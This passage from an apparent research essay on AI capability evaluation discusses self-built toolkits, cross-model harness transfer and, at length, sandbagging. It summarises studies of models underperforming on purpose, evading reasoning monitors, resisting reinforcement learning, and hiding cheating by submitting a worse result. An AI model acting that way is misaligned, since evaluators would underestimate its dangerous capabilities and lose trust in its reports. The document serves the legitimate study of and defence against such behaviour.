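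Within a row, the harness stays the same and the player changes. With Sol's harnesses, Terra scores 19 points lower than Sol, and Luna about 24 lower. Terra gains only three points over using its own harnesses, and Luna only one. A much better builder barely helped them, so their main problem is in playing.

The empty cells limit these conclusions. Sonnet may be a poor player as well as a poor builder, but nobody has tested it with Sol's harnesses. Nobody has tested Sol with Terra's harnesses either. There is some evidence that Terra is also bad at revising its harnesses. With Terra as the player in both cases, it completed 64 held-out levels using its first versions and 22 using its last.

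The two weaknesses can also make each other worse. Sonnet's builders received six sets of records to learn from, and five of them didn't contain a single completed level. A weak player's scores can also fail to show how good a harness is. Revision changed the scores of Sol's three harnesses by +33, −15 and −11 points when Sol played, but by at most about 8 points when Terra or Luna played. Testing a toolkit with a cheap, weak model may therefore reveal very little about how well a strong model would do with it.

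A difference within a row can also mean that the harness suits one model's habits better than another's. If all four combinations of two models *A* and *B* are available, an evaluator can estimate this fit as

*F* = *S*(*A*, *A*) + *S*(*B*, *B*) − *S*(*A*, *B*) − *S*(*B*, *A*).

A model's general strength as a builder or user cancels out in *F*, so a positive value means that the models do better with their own toolkits than those strengths would predict. For Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-235B in the study by Lin and colleagues, *F* is 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, −2.2 on MCP-Atlas and 1.1 on SkillsBench, which shows no clear advantage for using their own toolkits or each other's.

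Whole harnesses seem to be more closely tied to the model that built them than skills are. In *HarnessDev*, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the harnesses that the other models had built. Claude Opus 4.8's harnesses scored 69.3 on SWE-Bench Pro with Opus and 33.0 with Gemini. Qwen 3.7 Max's harnesses scored 32.3 on BrowseComp with Qwen and 49.9 with Gemini, so Qwen had built better search harnesses than its own results suggested. These swaps alone can't separate how well a harness fits a model from how strong the model is, because Gemini may be worse than Opus at coding and better than Qwen at searching.

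The ten rounds of revision give cleaner evidence, because they allow a comparison of Gemini with itself before and after each builder's changes:

| Builder | Held-out gain when the builder runs the harness | Held-out gain when Gemini runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +4.4 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +3.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +1.4 | −1.1 |

Each of the four builders' revisions helped that builder more than they helped Gemini, and GPT-5.5's revisions seriously hurt Gemini's performance. Gemini's general weaknesses can't explain these results, because Gemini had them before the revisions too.

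A spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4's runs helped every model that used it, while these revisions mostly didn't help other models, probably because they were a different kind of change. Advice about spreadsheets applies whichever model uses it. But 58 of the 64 revisions examined in HarnessDev changed how the harness controls the run, and a step limit or retry rule that suits one model may cut another off. The builder's strength also seems to matter more for code than for short skills, given how badly Sol did with Sonnet's harnesses.

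An evaluator's choice of which model's runs guide the toolkit may matter more than the choice of which model writes it, at least for code. A sensible procedure is to give the tested model's development records to two or three builders, including the model itself, and keep the toolkit that scores best on development tasks. Using an outside builder also partly guards against a model that underperforms on purpose.

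### Whose ability the score measures

A model's score with another model's toolkit is a valid lower bound on its capability ceiling, as long as the toolkit stays within the budget and its builder didn't see the held-out tasks. For example, in the Evo-Bench study by Huang, Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score with GPT-5.6 Sol's harness shows that it can perform at least that well when given the harness, but isn't evidence that it could have built the harness itself.

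A low score with a borrowed toolkit is much harder to interpret, because the toolkit may be bad or may not suit the model. Gemini's score of 33.0 on SWE-Bench Pro with Opus's harnesses therefore doesn't measure what Gemini can do on that benchmark.

A high score can also come almost entirely from the builder's work. For example, Opus wrote an ALFWorld program for a small Qwen model, but the program never called Qwen. Crediting Qwen with the program's score would be absurd, although doing so technically satisfies the definition of a lower bound. Evaluators can check for this by rerunning the toolkit with a much weaker model using it. If the score hardly falls, it comes mostly from the toolkit.

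Which score matters depends on the threat. Someone who wants to misuse a model can have any other available model write tools for it, so the relevant score for misuse is the model's best with any available model's tools. For a model acting on its own, the relevant score is the one with tools it could build or obtain itself, including borrowed tools if it can download toolkits or call a stronger model. If it can't, Sol's good harnesses don't show what Terra would do alone, and the score with self-built tools is the one to report.

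## When the model may be underperforming on purpose

A model with good tools can still score badly on purpose. If a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities would lead to stricter safeguards, retraining or a decision not to release the model, the model may fail to avoid those outcomes. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on an evaluation *sandbagging*. It is a threat to every capability evaluation, and letting the model build its own tools gives the model one more opportunity to sandbag.

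### Holding back in building and in use

When a model builds its own toolkit, its score depends on how much effort it puts into building the tools as well as into using them on the scored tasks, whereas with a human-built toolkit only its effort on the scored tasks affects the score.

The numbers in this example and in the table are invented. A model that does its best solves 25% of the tasks with a bare command line, 40% with a human-built toolkit and 60% with the best tools it can build. If the model holds back when building tools, they add nothing, and if it holds back when using tools, it deliberately fails half the tasks it could have solved.

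| Where the model holds back | Bare | Human-built tools | Self-built tools | Higher of the two toolkits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 25% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Only in building | 25% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Only in use | 12.5% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| In both | 12.5% | 20% | 12.5% | 20% |

The second row shows the case against self-building. An evaluator who relied only on self-built tools would report 25% for a model that can reach 60%, and would have got a more accurate estimate by not letting the model build tools. The low score wouldn't look suspicious, because it would suggest that the model builds poor tools. The one-shot skills in SkillsBench also lowered scores, and no one suspected sandbagging.

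In the third row, the human-built toolkit gives no protection against deliberate underperformance. It yields 20%, while the self-built one yields 30% and also leaves the evaluator with a good toolkit to try on another model.

More generally, let *b* be the share of the possible gain that the model's tools deliver, and *u* the share of solvable tasks that it doesn't fail on purpose. Then

self-built score = *u* × (25 + 35*b*), and human-built score = *u* × 40.

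The self-built toolkit scores higher whenever *b* is above 15/35, or about 0.43, regardless of *u*. The evaluator can therefore learn something about how the model built its tools from which toolkit scores higher, but not how hard it tried when using them. A low *b* can result from a lack of skill as easily as from a lack of effort.

A model might instead aim for a fixed score, such as 20%, with every toolkit. It would then score 20% in all three conditions, and adding more toolkits wouldn't help.

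An evaluator can test a frozen toolkit before the model uses it, or give it to another model. But a model builds and uses in-task tools in the same run, which makes it harder to tell where an attempt went wrong.

### Models that hold back when told or trained to

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could selectively underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) recounts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI scheming, points out that those researchers had prompted the model to give wrong answers. It also describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly.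 The model did worse than without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is closer to sandbagging for a purpose, although the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which researchers prompted models to reach chosen accuracy levels on a test of general knowledge. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to this prompting.

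An evaluator can stop this kind of sandbagging by removing the instruction. Recovering an ability that a model hides by default is harder to study, because researchers need to know that the ability is there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured the full ability with the password, then tried to recover it without the password.

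On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one part of a problem set also improved performance on other parts. Poor demonstrations recovered less. Training on a weaker model's answers raised the locked model above that weaker model but not to its own full ability. When the researchers could judge answers but had no good demonstrations, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, still often worked.

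These were small models, mostly with about seven billion parameters, that had learned to imitate a weak model. They had no goal that staying locked would serve.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether people can tell which models are sandbagging. Researchers at AISI, Anthropic and the safety organisation FAR.AI split into two teams. The red team prepared five models. One, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task. Another, Oak, underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles that the model solves with tools. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits that might look suspicious. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which of five evaluations. For comparison, it had a small model known to be benign.

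In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, accusing all three benign models and concluding that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few demonstrations. It then caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but it became less sure about Oak and ended with two of the five correct.

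Some of the results in the table come from tests that Taylor and colleagues ran after the game.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures with tools | Many false alarms |
| Varying the prompt | Little gain | 8-point gain on the security puzzles | Some gained more than Cedar |
| Probes for deception | Clear signal on many tests | No useful signal | Some false alarms |
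| Training on one solved example from the same test | Full recovery | 35-point gain | Sometimes about 10 points, and far more at tic-tac-toe |
| Training on examples from other tests | Mostly large gains | Almost no gain | Some gains |
| Training not to refuse requests | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, were the best method in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. Taylor and colleagues later tried probes trained specifically on sandbagging, which were about as useful as the ones for deception. Adding random noise to the models' weights raised scores slightly more where a model was sandbagging than where it wasn't, but not reliably. Sparse autoencoders, which split internal activity into more readable features, gave suggestive results, but an untampered model also had a feature that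 could have looked like evidence of sandbagging.

Training on one solved example worked on both sandbaggers, but the blue team ran out of time to set it up for tasks with tools and so missed Oak. The training also did more than undo the sandbagging. Oak gained 35 points on the security puzzles, compared with only 13 from the red team's own unlocking method. Benign models sometimes improved too, so improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect.

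Judging a model by how well it is expected to perform can cause false alarms. The benign model Yew was a copy of the blue team's own comparison model, with layers that did nothing added to make it seem larger. The team expected a larger model to perform better, so they mistook Yew's ordinary failures for sandbagging.

The game had one blue team, and both sandbaggers came from the same base model. The red team had also trained them directly to underperform. A model that had to decide when to underperform might reveal that it was doing so in its written reasoning, or might adapt to the evaluator's methods and be harder to catch.

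### Coding, research and system cards

Building a toolkit is more like coding or research than like answering questions. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when prompted, could sandbag machine-learning experiments and research decisions in ways that simple AI monitors missed but people would have noticed. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (Ward et al., 2025) reports that agents doing AI research tasks could hit a chosen score below their real ability. The monitors in that study were good at detecting sabotaged code but worse at detecting sandbagging.

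The same difference probably applies to toolkits. A monitor or a test could find a fault that a model plants in a tool, but a toolkit that is mediocre, or that lacks the one tool the tasks require, may contain no fault to find.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for a much stronger model. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had got wrong on purpose. The same monitor flagged nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers.

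An internal software-engineering benchmark is closer to tool-building. When Astra had the same instructions on this benchmark, the monitor that read its reasoning caught none of the sandbagging. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also sees the model's actions, caught 2.1%. Even when Astra wasn't told to evade monitoring, this layer caught less than half. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't sandbagged on this benchmark even when told to, so the ability to sandbag seems to have grown quickly.

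There is less evidence about what models do without such instructions. The system card includes outside tests of Astra on research tasks. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research unprompted. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo didn't find the low rate very reassuring, because in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test.

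*Sandbagging*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that Anthropic had another Claude model grade 1,000 evaluation transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview for signs of sandbagging. A companion page, *Overview*, mentions one apparent case. Mythos used leaked answers to train predictive models that were unfairly accurate, then submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. It seems to have been hiding that it had cheated rather than hiding an ability. But a model building its own tools could underperform in the same way, by making a good tool and submitting a worse one.

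These studies measured models holding back on answers, code and experiments, but none had a model build a bad toolkit on purpose and then use it. The argument that the evaluation relies on the model's effort twice, in building the tools and in using them, therefore rests on reasoning and on the coding results. Researchers could easily test this directly by training or instructing a model to hold back only in building, only in use, in both or in neither, and then seeing whether evaluators who didn't know which was which could tell the toolkits apart.

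### Running a human-built toolkit as well

The simplest safeguard is to test the model with a human-built toolkit as well every time and report the higher valid score. A score is valid if the model had no access to the answers or the grader. In the invented example, this raises the reported score from 25% to 40% when the model holds back only while building tools. The reported score can never be lower than a valid score with the human-built toolkit, so the added reliance on the model's effort does harm only if self-built tools replace human-built ones.

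Self-building can still replace some human work by taking its budget. If half the money for engineers goes to the model's building phase, the human-built toolkit may get worse, so an evaluator worried about sandbagging should pay for that toolkit first.

A sandbagging model could also influence which toolkit the evaluator chooses. Evaluators usually choose based on development tasks, so the model could deliberately do better on those tasks with the worse toolkit. Running both toolkits on the held-out tasks and using the higher score prevents this. Luck will inflate that score slightly, but overestimating a model is usually safer than underestimating it in a test of dangerous capabilities.

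This safeguard does nothing about a model that holds back when using the tools. In the example's second row, it also fails to reveal 20 points of the model's capability, because the people who built the toolkit didn't think of whatever would have raised the model's score to 60%.

### Having another model build the tools

With an outside builder, the evaluator doesn't have to trust the tested model to try hard at building tools. If another model could build tools that brought the tested model to 55%, the evaluator would report 55% in the second row instead of 40%. In the last row, where the model also fails half its tasks on purpose, the figure would rise from 20% to 27.5%. Using an outside builder probably loses little for skills, since models gained about as much from other models' skills as from their own, though whole harnesses transferred less well.

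The outside builder usually works from records of the tested model's runs on development tasks. If the model held back on those tasks, the records contain staged failures, and the builder may write tools for problems the model doesn't have. Using records from a different model avoids this but loses information about the tested model's real weaknesses. The builder might also underperform on purpose, especially if it is closely related to the tested model and had similar training. Choosing a builder from another developer lowers that risk.

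Evaluators can also reverse the swap and give another model the tested model's toolkit. If the other model does much better with it than with a bare command line, the tested model built useful tools, and any poor score of its own must come from how it used them. That doesn't prove it underperformed on purpose, because GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna played the ARC-AGI-3 games poorly even with a stronger model's harnesses.

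### Comparing the tools with the model's other code

Tools are programs, and most evaluators already know how well a model programs. If a model resolves three quarters of real software issues but writes tools full of elementary bugs, the discrepancy needs explaining.

Models that seem to be trying also build bad toolkits. GPT-5.6 Luna crippled its own harness, and nearly half of the ARC-AGI-3 builds got worse with revision. Deciding what to build is a different skill from writing code. A poor toolkit is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 50 holds back when building tools. Suppose also that the toolkit is worse than the model's coding would predict for 80% of the models that hold back and 40% of those that don't. Then only about 4% of the models with disappointing toolkits are sandbagging.

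A narrower comparison would work better. The evaluator can have a person or another model specify a tool, ask the tested model to write it, and run hidden tests on the result. The tested model then has an ordinary programming task and doesn't have to decide what to build, so its failures are easier to compare with its usual record. This comparison still can't reveal a model that also sandbags on coding tests, because its usual record would be too low. It also doesn't show whether the model would have thought of the right tool.

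### Training the model on the task

Training has the best record of recovering hidden ability, but the kind of training matters. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studied models that resist reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good attempts, so if a model never makes any, there is nothing to reinforce. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write faulty code when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. It normally passed about 65% of test cases, but only about 20% when it saw those signs. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure. Training on good solutions from a smaller model restored full performance in about 100 steps.

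In another experiment, Jang and colleagues had a model answer biology questions with a search tool. Under reinforcement learning, it used the tool more often and answered less accurately in the setting where it had learned to hold back. Counting tool calls as a sign of effort would have misled an evaluator.

Good demonstrations may not exist for tasks at the edge of what people can do. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to recover a sandbagging model's hidden ability using only weaker models. They first trained the sandbagging model on a weak model's answers, then used reinforcement learning with the weak model as judge. The first step stopped the model from habitually failing, and the second reinforced its better attempts. Together, the two steps recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, according to the AI news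 site The Decoder.

The method depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the model could tell them apart, it behaved well in training and went back to sandbagging afterwards. The Decoder reports that, with the weakest supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Since Astra often noted that it might be in a test, evaluators can't assume that current models will be unable to tell the difference.

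Training a model to use tools well may not stop it from building them badly, just as training on examples from other tests hardly helped with Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. An evaluator would also need demonstrations of good toolkits. A human-built toolkit could serve as one, but the model might then copy it instead of making an independent attempt.

Training can't replace the toolkit either. As Greenblatt and colleagues note, fine-tuning doesn't help estimate how much a model would gain from tools or a better harness. It also changes the model, so the new score is most relevant to people who could train the model themselves. Outside evaluators often can't train a company's model.

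Evaluators with access to a model's internals may eventually have an alternative. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) restored full performance in three small models by changing their internal activity at a single layer. As in nearly all of this work, the researchers had installed the sandbagging themselves, and it may be shallower than sandbagging a model develops on its own.

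### Human-built toolkits are exposed too

A model can also sandbag when people build its tools. The evidence on sandbagging comes from models that answered questions, wrote code or used tools that people had supplied. Oak underperformed only on a test where the evaluators gave it tools in the usual format.

A standard harness can contribute to deliberate underperformance, because a model that has seen it before may recognise that it is being tested. Jang and colleagues trained models to sandbag, and one of them did so when it saw a sign of a common evaluation framework. Tools that the model builds itself won't contain such signs unless the model adds them, although the harness around them still might.

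A separate building phase also lets the evaluator present tool-building as ordinary engineering. An agent can write a good browser or file parser without knowing that a test of dangerous capabilities will follow. If it sandbags only when it recognises such a test, it has no reason to build a bad browser. It could still hold back once the scored tasks begin, but by then another model can use the same browser. METR suggests having a second team try to beat the result, and that team could start from the tested model's tools.
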